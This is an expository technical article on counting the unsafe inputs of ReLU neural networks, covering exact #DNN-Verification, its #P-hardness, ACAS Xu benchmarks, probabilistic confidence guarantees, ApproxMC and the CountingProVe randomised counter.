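# Counting the unsafe inputs of a neural network by combining random sampling with exact verification

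## The counting problem and the cost of an exact answer

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in a region, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The usual question is whether the region contains an input on which the network breaks a stated safety rule. The counting version is how much of the region is unsafe. Earlier work had counted violations only for binarised networks, whose weights and activations take two values. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, posed the question for general networks, gave an algorithm that answers it exactly, and proved that the problem is among the hardest counting problems known. Their algorithm is practical only for very small networks, so they and others turned to randomised counters such as CountingProVe, which counts exactly inside one randomly chosen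 box.

### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each node computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Marzari and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs as their running example. On the input (1, 0), its first weighted sums are 5 and −1, the ReLU nodes turn these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5.

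A property consists of an input region and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. The region is usually a box, with one interval for each input. For the toy network, the region is the unit square, where both inputs are between 0 and 1, and the condition is that the output is at least 0. The input (1, 0) breaks this condition. One such input, called a violation, is enough to show that the network fails the property.

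A verifier is a program that looks for such an input. It returns SAT, together with an example, if a violation exists, and UNSAT if none does. A verifier is sound if its answers are correct, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. From here on, "complete verifier" means one that is also sound. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that their method is both. A ReLU node is either active, when it passes its value on, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether a violation exists for that combination of states. With $n$ ReLU nodes there can be $2^n$ combinations, so Reluplex delays splitting on a node's two states for as long as it can. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the nodes often made it unnecessary to split on the rest. Verifiers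 have kept developing since then, and a yearly competition compares them on standard hardware and file formats. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round.

### What a count adds

Marzari and colleagues took small random networks and measured how badly each one failed. Two of these, Model_2_20 and Model_2_68, have two inputs each and fail the same property. A verifier returns SAT and one counterexample for each, which doesn't help someone choose between them. By exact count, 20.78% of the input region is unsafe for the first network and 68.05% for the second. Training could also aim to reduce this count. An exact counter produces a list of the unsafe areas along the way, which a separate safeguard could use to decide when to block the network's action.

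Write $P$ for the set of inputs in the region and $\Gamma$ for the set of violations among them. The violation rate (VR) and the safe rate (SR) are

$$\mathrm{VR}=\frac{|\Gamma|}{|P|},\qquad \mathrm{SR}=\frac{|P\setminus\Gamma|}{|P|}=1-\mathrm{VR}.$$

The papers count points on a grid, at machine precision or to a fixed number of decimal places, so that both sets are finite. In a continuous domain, volume replaces the count.

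The violation rate is also the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the region is unsafe. This is less informative than the probability of failure in use, because a robot or an aircraft encounters some inputs more often than others. A network whose violations fill a thousandth of the region could still fail constantly if the inputs it encounters in normal operation fall in that thousandth.

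### The exact counter

The exact algorithm needs only a complete verifier and a way to cut a box in half. It starts with the whole region as a single box and proceeds as follows.

1. Run the verifier to see whether the box contains an unsafe input. If it contains none, the box is wholly safe and adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise, negate the output condition and run the verifier again, this time to see whether the box contains a safe input. If it contains none, the box is wholly unsafe and its full size goes into the count.
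3. If the box contains both kinds, split it into two equal parts and treat each part in the same way.

At least one of the two searches must find an input, since every input is either safe or unsafe. On a grid, the splitting has to end, because a box with one point is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The final boxes, which are the leaves of the tree of splits, cover the region without overlap, so the violation rate is the total size of the unsafe leaves divided by the size of the region.

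For the toy network, a grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 values per input, or 10,201 points. The counter finds 8,951 unsafe points, a violation rate of 87.7%, and 1,250 safe ones. Any complete verifier can perform the two searches, but Marzari and colleagues note that an incomplete one can inflate the final count.

Most of the work goes into boxes that straddle the border between safe and unsafe inputs. A large box well inside either side needs only one or two calls to the verifier, whereas a box on the border keeps splitting, possibly down to single grid points. If each of $d$ inputs has $k$ grid values and the border runs at a slant across the region, it passes through roughly $k^{d-1}$ grid cells. With $k=1000$, that is about a thousand cells for two inputs and about $10^{12}$ for five. This estimate is rough, and a border along the sides of the boxes would require far less work, but it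 explains why adding a few inputs can increase the work so much.

### Why exact counting is hard in theory

The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Its counting counterpart, #P, contains the problems of counting those solutions. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and a fast exact algorithm for it would yield a fast one for every other problem in the class, where "fast" means that the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Katz and colleagues had argued that the yes/no verification question is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues point out that this does not automatically make the counting version #P-complete. The translation used to prove NP-completeness must also preserve the number of solutions for that conclusion to follow.

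The translation starts from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, and each alternative is a true/false variable or its negation. An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if it makes at least one alternative true in every clause. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments is #P-complete.

To turn a formula into a ReLU network, give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A node that computes $1-x$ does the work of negation. For a clause with alternatives $q_1,q_2,q_3$, the network computes

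$$y=1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

which is 0 when all three are 0 and exactly 1 otherwise; without the ReLU, a clause with two true alternatives would score 2. The output node adds up the $y$ values of all $m$ clauses, and the sum reaches $m$ only when every clause holds. Now let the safety condition be that the output stay below $m$. Each satisfying assignment is a violation, each violation is a satisfying assignment, and the two counts are equal.

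Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, illustrate the construction with three clauses over four variables. If the variables are called $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the formula is

$$(a\lor b\lor c)\land(\neg a\lor b\lor\neg c)\land(\neg b\lor c\lor d).$$

Four variables have 16 assignments. Each clause rules out two of them, and no two clauses rule out the same assignment, so ten assignments satisfy the formula. The corresponding network has exactly ten violations among its 16 possible inputs, a violation rate of 62.5%. Computing that rate exactly therefore also gives the number of solutions to the formula.

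Real networks accept fractions as well, and here the original proof had a flaw. Katz and colleagues added a component to each input that was meant to allow only values within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets every value between 0 and 1 through. Their replacement,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12,$$

equals zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. If a violation must also make this expression zero for every input, the one-to-one match survives on continuous inputs. (Marzari and colleagues work out their proof for inputs of 0 and 1, where the difficulty does not arise.) The violations in the repaired construction are isolated points, though, and isolated points have no volume. So the argument establishes the hardness of counting points, and a hardness result for volume would need a different construction.

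Because exact counting for ReLU networks is #P-complete, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. No such algorithm can exist if P ≠ NP, which remains an open question, but even P ≠ NP would not imply that exact counting needs exponential time. Until recently, the standard assumption behind claims of exponential lower bounds was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT on $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c>0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, which decides 3-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ times a polynomial, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives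 a separate algorithm that also counts the solutions in subexponential time.

None of this reduces the computation needed to count a network's violations. The translation above turns formulas into networks, but using a faster 3-SAT counter would require writing the network and its grid as a formula. Such translations can multiply the number of variables, which is why, according to Fortnow, the result brings nothing new for Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman problem. OpenAI's algorithm is also impractical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one.

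### The test networks and the measured cost

Two families of networks recur in experiments on counting. The first is a set of seven small random networks, which includes the two examples above. Each has two, five or ten inputs, all between 0 and 1, and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU nodes. The property concerns whether the output is strictly positive. In a name such as Model_5_50, the first number is the number of inputs and the second identifies the network. For the three networks whose exact rate is known, the second number is close to that rate in percent.

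The second family comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 prototype networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes are followed by five outputs, which score the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best advisory.

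Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, of which φ2 and φ3 matter most for counting. φ2 covers encounters in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more. In these encounters, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the highest score, which would rank it worst of the five options. Papers differ slightly even on the yes/no question of whether a network has violations. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, while Marzari and colleagues reported 34 failing networks.

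The violation rate on φ2 measures how often a network departs from the rule as written, so a high rate does not necessarily mean danger. Katz and colleagues report that the failures were later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

φ3 describes the opposite situation. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both at high speed (at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder). "Clear of conflict" must not receive the lowest score, since the network would then advise the aircraft to carry on. Katz and colleagues proved that φ3 holds on all 42 networks they tested. That makes it a useful check on any counter, because the correct violation rate is known to be zero.

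Marzari and colleagues ran the exact counter on a desktop computer with a 24-hour limit, using a complete verifier called BaB.

| Network and property | Inputs | Exact violation rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 20.78% | 234 minutes |
| Model_2_56 | 2 | 55.22% | 196 minutes |
| Model_2_68 | 2 | 68.05% | 210 minutes |
| Model_5_09, Model_5_50, Model_5_95 | 5 | no answer | 24 hours (limit) |
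| Model_10_76 | 10 | no answer | 24 hours (limit) |
| ACAS Xu networks on φ2 | 5 | no answer | 24 hours (limit) |

The small networks all have hidden layers of the same size, so the increase from under four hours to more than 24 comes with the extra inputs. A yes/no verifier is much faster. On φ2, the verifier α-β-CROWN found a violation in about 8 seconds on each of three ACAS Xu networks, and took 74 and 85 seconds to prove that two others had none.

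Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) explain in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* that a yes/no verifier can stop searching the tree at the first counterexample, while a counter must settle every box. For a network with five inputs, twelve splits per input and 5 seconds per check, they estimate $5\cdot2^{12}$ checks, or about 28 hours. This estimate is optimistic, because halving every box twelve times along each of the five inputs would produce $2^{60}$ boxes. Still, their faster exact counter, which uses tighter bounds and parallel computation on a graphics card, finished φ2 on three ACAS Xu networks in roughly 4.5 to 12 hours.

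## What a confidence guarantee on a count means

A randomised counter gives up certainty for speed. On one ACAS Xu network, the exact counter had not produced an answer for property φ2 after 24 hours. The randomised counter of Marzari and colleagues took four hours to place the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%, with a stated 99% confidence. The 99% is a probability over the counter's random choices, though it is easy to misread as a fact about the network or this one result.

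### Soundness with a chance of error

For a deterministic verifier, soundness is all or nothing: a single false answer on any network makes it unsound. A randomised counter can't meet that standard, because an unlucky series of draws can mislead it. The weaker standard is probabilistic soundness: for every network and property, the stated bound is false with probability at most δ. If $L(r)$ is the lower bound that the counter returns with random seed $r$, this means

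$$\Pr_r\big[L(r)\le \mathrm{VR}\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

Only $r$ is random; the network and its true violation rate are fixed, even if nobody knows the rate. With δ = 0.01, a thousand runs with fresh seeds on the same network would produce at most ten false bounds on average.

The 99% confidence therefore applies to the count and doesn't measure how often the network fails. For Model_2_68, the same counter put the violation rate between 66.21% and 69.1%, which means the network breaks its rule on about two inputs in three.

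The 99% confidence describes how reliably the method produces correct intervals, not how likely a particular finished interval is to be correct. For Model_2_20, the counter returned an interval of 19.7% to 22.6%, which contains the exact rate of 20.78%. An interval of 22% to 25% would have been wrong but would have carried the same 99% confidence. Usually the exact rate is unknown, and it is reasonable to trust a method that is rarely wrong. But giving a 99% probability that this particular interval is correct would also require a view, held before the run, of how likely the various rates were.

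A counter can be sound but useless. For example, one that always returns a lower bound of zero is sound for every network. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for a randomised counter whose output is checked by a program verified with a proof assistant. If the counter is broken and the checker rejects everything it produces, no wrong count gets through, but the user gets no count. Tan, Yang and colleagues therefore proved both that a wrong count passes with probability at most δ and that a counter whose output is always valid yields a sufficiently accurate count with probability at least 1 − δ.

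### Four forms of guarantee

Much of the vocabulary comes from programs that count the satisfying assignments of Boolean formulas. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) sorts approximate counters into those that bound the count from above or below, those that estimate it to within a factor, and those with no guarantee. Work on neural networks also uses additive intervals and statements about individual boxes. Each of these guarantees has a failure probability δ, but "tolerance" means something different in each.

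A lower bound $L$ limits the error in one direction only. "At least 2.35%" is compatible with a true rate of 2.4% or 90%. CountingProVe, the counter that produced the figures above, scales each estimate down by a tolerance factor β to make an overestimate less likely, but β does not limit how far the bound may fall below the true rate. An upper bound on the violation rate can be found by running the counter on the safe inputs instead and subtracting the resulting lower bound on the safe rate from one.

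Under an additive guarantee, the estimate is within η of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. If the estimate is 3% and η is 0.001, the claim is that the rate lies between 2.9% and 3.1%. The tolerance η is the same whether the true rate is a half or a millionth. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, use a related guarantee in their tool PROVERO, which tests whether the rate is below a threshold θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must answer "yes" if the rate is at most θ, and with the same probability it must answer "no" if the rate is above θ + η. If the rate is in between, either answer is acceptable. They calculate that direct estimation would take over 55 million samples with η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality would reduce that to about a fifth, and PROVERO itself uses a series of tests that need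 fewer samples.

In a multiplicative or (ε, δ) guarantee, tolerance is a ratio. The estimate $\widehat{\mathrm{VR}}$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\frac{\mathrm{VR}}{1+\varepsilon}\le\widehat{\mathrm{VR}}\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{VR}\right]\ge 1-\delta .$$

This ε is unrelated to the ε in ε-ProVe, which is a side length. Tan and colleagues give the example of a formula with 180 solutions. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the counter returned 184, although any answer from 100 to 324 would have met the guarantee. The definition varies between papers. *Sound Probabilistic #SAT with Projection* (Klebanov, Weigl and Weisbarth, 2016) allows a range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε times the true count. The two definitions are close for small ε, but at ε = 1 the second allows an estimate of zero for any count, while the first still requires at least half the true count.

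A purity guarantee applies to a single box, not to the total. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least a share R of the box has the label that the method gave it. If R = 0.995, up to 0.5% of a box labelled safe may be unsafe. For a box that fills a tenth of the region, that is up to 0.05% of the whole region. The tolerance here is the impurity allowed within a box, and a bound on the violation rate must also account for any part of the region that the boxes leave uncovered. ε-ProVe derives a guarantee of this kind from statistical tolerance limits.

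The differences are starkest for rare violations. Suppose that exactly one input in a million is unsafe.

| Guarantee | Answers it permits |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | Any bound from 0 to 1 in a million |
| Additive, η = 0.001 | Any estimate from 0 to 1,001 in a million |
| Multiplicative, ε = 0.8 | Any estimate from 0.56 to 1.8 in a million |
| Purity, R = 0.995 | The whole region as one "safe" box, which may contain up to 5,000 unsafe inputs in a million |

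The multiplicative guarantee distinguishes this network from one with no violations and from one that is five hundred times worse, which the additive guarantee can't do. It also permits an estimate of zero only if the true count is zero, so any method that provides it also answers the verifier's yes/no question of whether a violation exists. Providing it is therefore at least as hard as answering that question. Random sampling alone won't provide it. At a rate of one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million draws to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one violation. On a grid with five inputs and a thousand values per input, a single unsafe point has a rate of $10^{-15}$.

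### How formula counters achieve a multiplicative guarantee

ApproxMC, the counter that Chakraborty and colleagues introduced, does this with random parity constraints. For each constraint, a coin toss per variable determines whether that variable is included, and one more toss determines whether the number of true variables among those included must be even or odd. Every assignment has a one-half chance of satisfying the constraint, and for any two different assignments, whether one satisfies it is independent of whether the other does.

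ApproxMC adds random constraints until few enough solutions remain for a SAT solver, a program that finds satisfying assignments, to list them all. Each solution satisfies all $m$ constraints with probability $2^{-m}$, so ApproxMC multiplies the number of remaining solutions by $2^m$ to estimate the total.

Suppose a formula has 6,400 solutions and we add six random constraints that each keep half the solutions on average. The expected number of solutions that satisfy all six is 100. Whether one solution satisfies them is pairwise independent of whether another does, so the variance is at most the mean and the standard deviation is at most 10. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the count is off by 30% or more is then at most one in nine, however the solutions are arranged. Splitting the input space into boxes does not give this independence. Two neighbouring violations nearly always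 end up in the same half when a box is split, so one random box may contain most of the violations and another none. CountingProVe therefore uses Markov's inequality, which requires only the average.

In practice ApproxMC must also find the right number of constraints as it runs, which adds ways to fail. Tan and colleagues trace every failure of a single round to at least one of four events, with probabilities of at most 1/62.5, 1/20.68, 1/10.84 and 1/4.92. They combine these using the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances, whether or not the events are independent. A round therefore fails with probability at most 0.36.

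A single round can fail 36% of the time, so ApproxMC runs many rounds and returns the median. The median is outside the permitted range only if at least half of the rounds' estimates are. The chance that most rounds fail is at most 18.9% with nine rounds, which is enough for δ = 0.2, but the bound is 21.7% with seven. The original version prescribed 137 rounds for the same δ, so most of the saving since then has come from sharper analysis of what can go wrong. In *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025) made the sixth version 1.65 to 2.46 times faster by choosing better internal settings, without changing ε or δ.

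### From formulas to binarised networks, but not to ReLU networks

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) extends the (ε, δ) guarantee to binarised networks with a tool called NPAQ. The weights and node outputs of these networks take only two values, so each node is equivalent to a condition of the form "at least $k$ of these variables are true", which a Boolean formula can express.

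The translation adds variables for the intermediate steps, which could make the count wrong. A common kind of translation preserves only whether a solution exists, so one unsafe input might become several solutions of the formula. NPAQ uses a translation in which the solutions, restricted to the input variables, are exactly the unsafe inputs. An approximate formula counter then counts the distinct assignments to the input variables, and its guarantee applies directly to the number of unsafe inputs of the network.

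The experiments covered 1,056 formulas and 84 networks with 4,692 to 53,010 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of the formulas within 24 hours each, and its running time didn't depend on the true count. This is consistent with the hardness of the problem because a SAT solver handles the difficult part and can take exponential time. The paper proves that no polynomial-time randomised method can give this guarantee for all binarised networks unless NP = RP, where RP is the class of yes/no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with errors on one side only.

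This does not solve the counting problem for ordinary ReLU networks. Marzari and colleagues point out that binarising a network does not in general preserve its violations. The binarised copy is a different function, so even an exact count of its unsafe inputs can be badly wrong for the original.

Running ApproxMC's method on the ReLU network itself looks more promising. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a result of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani that approximate counting for formulas is fast given a solver that decides whether a formula has a solution. Complete verifiers can play that role for ReLU networks, but they would also have to handle the method's parity constraints. A verifier bounds the network's output over a box. A parity constraint on the binary digits of the inputs leaves points scattered all over the box, so the verifier can't simply switch to a smaller box.

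One could also write the network's floating-point arithmetic as a bit-level formula, but even the yes/no question is hard at this level of detail. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 375, but in the same configuration it also gave 69 wrong ones and reached no verdict on the rest.

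CountingProVe took a different formula counter as its model, SampleCount, which gives only a lower bound.

### Many claims at once

Suppose a developer checks 100 properties of a network, each at 99% confidence. If the errors are independent and each bound has the full 1% chance of being false, all 100 bounds are true with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6%, so at least one is false with probability 63.4%.

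The union bound on the probability that at least one of the 100 bounds is wrong is $100\times0.01=1$, which guarantees nothing. This worst case can occur if the runs share random numbers. Every seed could make exactly one bound false, with a different bound false for each hundredth of the seeds. Each bound would then have its 99% confidence, but the full list would never be correct.

To have 99% confidence in the whole list, the developer can set δ = 0.0001 for each property. In most of these methods, the number of samples or repetitions grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$, so reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the work per property.

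The same correction applies to a single interval, since either end can be wrong. Marzari and colleagues state the same confidence for the interval as for each end. In their experiments, each end is wrong with probability at most $2^{-7}$, or 0.78%. By the union bound, the interval therefore has a confidence of at least 98.4%, not the 99% they report. Raising the number of repetitions for each end from 350 to 383 would guarantee 99%.

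### Reporting the best of several runs

Suppose the developer wants a low upper bound on the violation rate for one property, runs the counter ten times with different seeds, and reports the lowest bound "with 99% confidence". If any of the ten bounds is below the true rate, the reported bound is too. With independent runs, the chance of this can be as high as 9.6% for ten runs and 39.5% for fifty. Stopping at the first result that looks good also raises the chance of a false bound, as does trying different parameter settings and keeping the best result.

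Repeating the run does not weaken the guarantee if the method specifies how to combine the results. If the developer had reported the highest of the ten upper bounds, the claim would be false only if all ten bounds were below the true count. ApproxMC calculates its number of rounds in advance and always returns the median, and its stated δ accounts for this.

The remedy is to fix the seeds, the number of runs, the parameters and the combining rule before looking at any result, and then report the outcome whatever it is. Reporting the best of $k$ runs is also valid if each is run at δ/$k$. Runs that time out need a rule too. Replacing them with new runs can favour seeds that lead to easy parts of the region, but recording a lower bound of zero, or an upper bound of 100%, is always safe.

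In the system of Tan and colleagues, a trusted outside source supplies the random bits to both the counter and the checker, so the counter can't choose its own. A user could still run the whole system repeatedly and keep only one certificate, so the seeds need to be recorded beforehand.

The guarantee applies only if the network was final before sampling began. If a developer retrains a network until the count with one fixed seed looks good, the network has adapted to that seed's random draws, so the final version needs a new count with a fresh seed.

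### What the guarantee assumes

The failure probability δ covers only the risk that the random draws are unrepresentative. The guarantee assumes that the draws are independent and uniform, that any verifier used is correct, and that the analyzed network computes the same function as the one in use.

Even uniform sampling is easy to get wrong. More than 99% of the 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1 are below 0.5, so choosing evenly among them is very different from choosing evenly by volume. The code can also have bugs. While formalising ApproxMC, Tan and colleagues found that its random bits were slightly biased and that certain seeds could send it into an infinite loop. They also found a bug in how the underlying SAT solver handled parity constraints, which the solver's routine randomised tests could not detect. All of these problems have since been fixed.

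Verifiers for neural networks have similar problems. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted violations that the usual search methods fail to find, so a verifier that declares any of these cases safe must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in α-β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took the top two places in the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, but the organisers generally don't know the true answer in advance.

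If the verifier wrongly declares a box safe, the count of violations comes out too low. A lower bound on the violation rate is then weaker but still true, while the upper bound may be false because it rests on a count of safe inputs that includes unsafe ones. More repetitions don't help, since the verifier can make the same mistake every time.

The last assumption is that arithmetic is exact. Proofs about networks usually treat the weights and sums as real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes out as 0, and in 64-bit as 1. The result also depends on the order of the operations, which can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to produce false results from two verifiers.

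*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how an attacker can use differences in floating-point arithmetic to hide backdoors in image classifiers. Small groups of weights detect the precision or the order of summation and switch on a hidden behaviour. One classifier was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten, on the same graphics card and software. Every verifier tested missed at least two of the backdoors.

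These networks are malicious by design, and ordinary ones behave much better. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied certificates that no change to an image up to a given size alters its class, and searched for cases where rounding makes them false. For three normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the search found such cases only for changes of about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$, and none at the usual sizes (0.141 to 0.3). When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at the usual sizes. For an ordinary network, rounding therefore probably matters only in a very thin layer along the border between safe and unsafe inputs. That layer is negligible if the violation rate is 3%, but it could make the difference between a rate of zero and one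 in a million.

Plain sampling of the deployed network avoids the last two assumptions, because it uses no verifier and observes the real system's outputs, including any rounding. PROVERO, for instance, only needs to run the network on independently drawn inputs. It also works for networks that behave randomly, as long as one run doesn't affect the next. The inputs must still come from the right distribution, and the test has to use the same hardware, software and batch size as the deployed system. The second of those backdoored classifiers, for example, works correctly in batches of ten, so sampling it that way would miss its failures.

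## CountingProVe: a random box counted exactly

CountingProVe uses a series of coin tosses to narrow the input region to one small box, counts the violations in that box exactly, and scales that count up to the whole region. Marzari and colleagues adapted it from SampleCount, a counter for Boolean formulas that Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in *From Sampling to Model Counting* (2007).

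### SampleCount

An older way to count the solutions of a formula starts from a sample of them. If 60% of the sampled solutions set the variable $x_1$ to true, the method fixes $x_1$ to true, counts the solutions of the simpler formula that remains, and divides that count by 0.6. It repeats this step, fixing more variables, until an exact counter can handle the rest. The method is accurate if the samples are close to uniform, but drawing solutions uniformly is very hard, and the errors in the ratios multiply. ApproxCount, a program that uses this method with a heuristic sampler, estimated the number of 11 × 11 Latin squares with a fixed first row and column at $5.1\times10^{40}$, while the true number is $5.4\times10^{33}$.

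SampleCount uses its samples only to choose which variable to fix next, and leaves the ratios out of the count. It then tosses a fair coin for the variable's value and doubles the count either way. Suppose a formula has $M$ solutions and $x_1$ is true in two thirds of them. The total is $2\times\frac{2M}{3}=\frac{4M}{3}$ if the coin sets $x_1$ to true and $2\times\frac{M}{3}=\frac{2M}{3}$ if it sets $x_1$ to false, so the average is exactly $M$. A bad sampler can't shift this average, although it can increase the spread. SampleCount therefore looks for a variable that is true in about half the sampled solutions, so that both outcomes give nearly the same total.

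After fixing $s$ variables, SampleCount runs an exact counter on the remaining formula and multiplies the count by $2^{s-\alpha}$, where the slack $\alpha$ makes an overestimate less likely. It repeats this procedure and reports the smallest result. On a circuit-design formula with nearly 9,000 variables, SampleCount fixed about 3,000 at random, and an exact counter handled the rest in under two minutes. This gave a lower bound of $5.9\times10^{1339}$ solutions with 99% confidence. Exact counters run on the full formula had produced no result after 12 hours.

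### From variables to intervals

Unlike a Boolean variable, which can't be split further once it is fixed to one of its two values, a network's input ranges over an interval that can be cut at any point and cut again later. CountingProVe therefore uses samples to choose where to cut. It takes the inputs in turn, draws violations from the current box, and cuts at their median, which leaves about half of them on each side. The two sides may have very different widths, so the formula for the estimate has to include the size of the final box.

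Fixing a Boolean variable also removes it from the formula, whereas a network keeps all its inputs and nodes however small the box is. Small boxes are still easier to count because more of the ReLU nodes stay active or inactive throughout the box, and there is less border between safe and unsafe inputs to trace. If no single variable is balanced, SampleCount can tie two variables together, making them always equal or always opposite. CountingProVe lacks this option. The equivalent for a box would be a slanted cut, and the resulting parts would no longer be boxes.

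CountingProVe takes a network, a property, the number of repetitions $t$, the number of violations $m$ to sample before each cut, and the tolerance factor β. One repetition runs as follows.

1. Start with the whole region and set $s=0$.
2. Try to count the violations in the current box exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second. If the count finishes, go to step 7.
3. Sample the box uniformly to find $m$ violations. If there are too few, continue with those found, or choose the cut at random.
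4. Take the next input in the cycle and cut the box at the median of the sampled violations along that input.
5. Toss a fair coin to decide which part to keep, and discard the other.
6. Add 1 to $s$ and return to step 2.
7. Calculate the estimate

$$\widehat{\mathrm{VR}}=2^{\,s-\beta}\cdot \mathrm{VR}_\ell\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{s}\alpha_i .$$

In this formula, $\mathrm{VR}_\ell$ is the exact violation rate of the last box $\ell$, and $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of the box that remained after the $i$-th cut. The product of these fractions is the last box's share of the whole region. After $t$ repetitions, CountingProVe returns the smallest estimate as its lower bound. Every repetition must start from the whole region. The published pseudocode omits this reset, but the proof depends on it.

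Early attempts at an exact count nearly always time out, so in their experiments Marzari and colleagues made a fixed number of cuts before the first attempt. They made 17 cuts for the two-input network Model_2_56 and 45 for the larger networks.

Marzari's *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, a doctoral thesis from February 2026, illustrates one descent through the unit square. The first cut keeps the points whose first input is below 0.4, the second keeps those whose second input is above 0.4, and the third keeps those whose first input is between 0.2 and 0.4. These cuts keep 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 of the remaining area, so the last box fills 12% of the square. An exact count shows that 82% of this box is unsafe, which gives an initial estimate for the whole square of $2^3\times0.12\times0.82$, or 78.7%. With β = 0.02, CountingProVe multiplies this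 estimate by a tolerance factor of $2^{-0.02}=0.986$, which lowers it to 77.6%. The true rate is 80%.

### Good and bad cuts

Suppose a region with a single input is divided into a row of 16 equal cells, and cells 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 12 are unsafe. The true unsafe rate is 6/16, or 37.5%. The table shows what CountingProVe would return after one cut, without the tolerance factor.

| Cut | Part kept | Unsafe share of the part | Part's share of the region | Estimate |
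|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cell 4 | Cells 1–4 | 3/4 | 4/16 | 6/16 |
| After cell 4 | Cells 5–16 | 3/12 | 12/16 | 6/16 |
| After cell 8 | Cells 1–8 | 5/8 | 8/16 | 10/16 |
| After cell 8 | Cells 9–16 | 1/8 | 8/16 | 2/16 |

The cut after cell 4 leaves three violations on each side, so the estimate is correct whichever side the coin flip selects, even though one side is three times as wide as the other. The cut after cell 8 splits the region evenly but leaves five violations on one side and one on the other. Both possible estimates are wrong, but their average is still 6/16.

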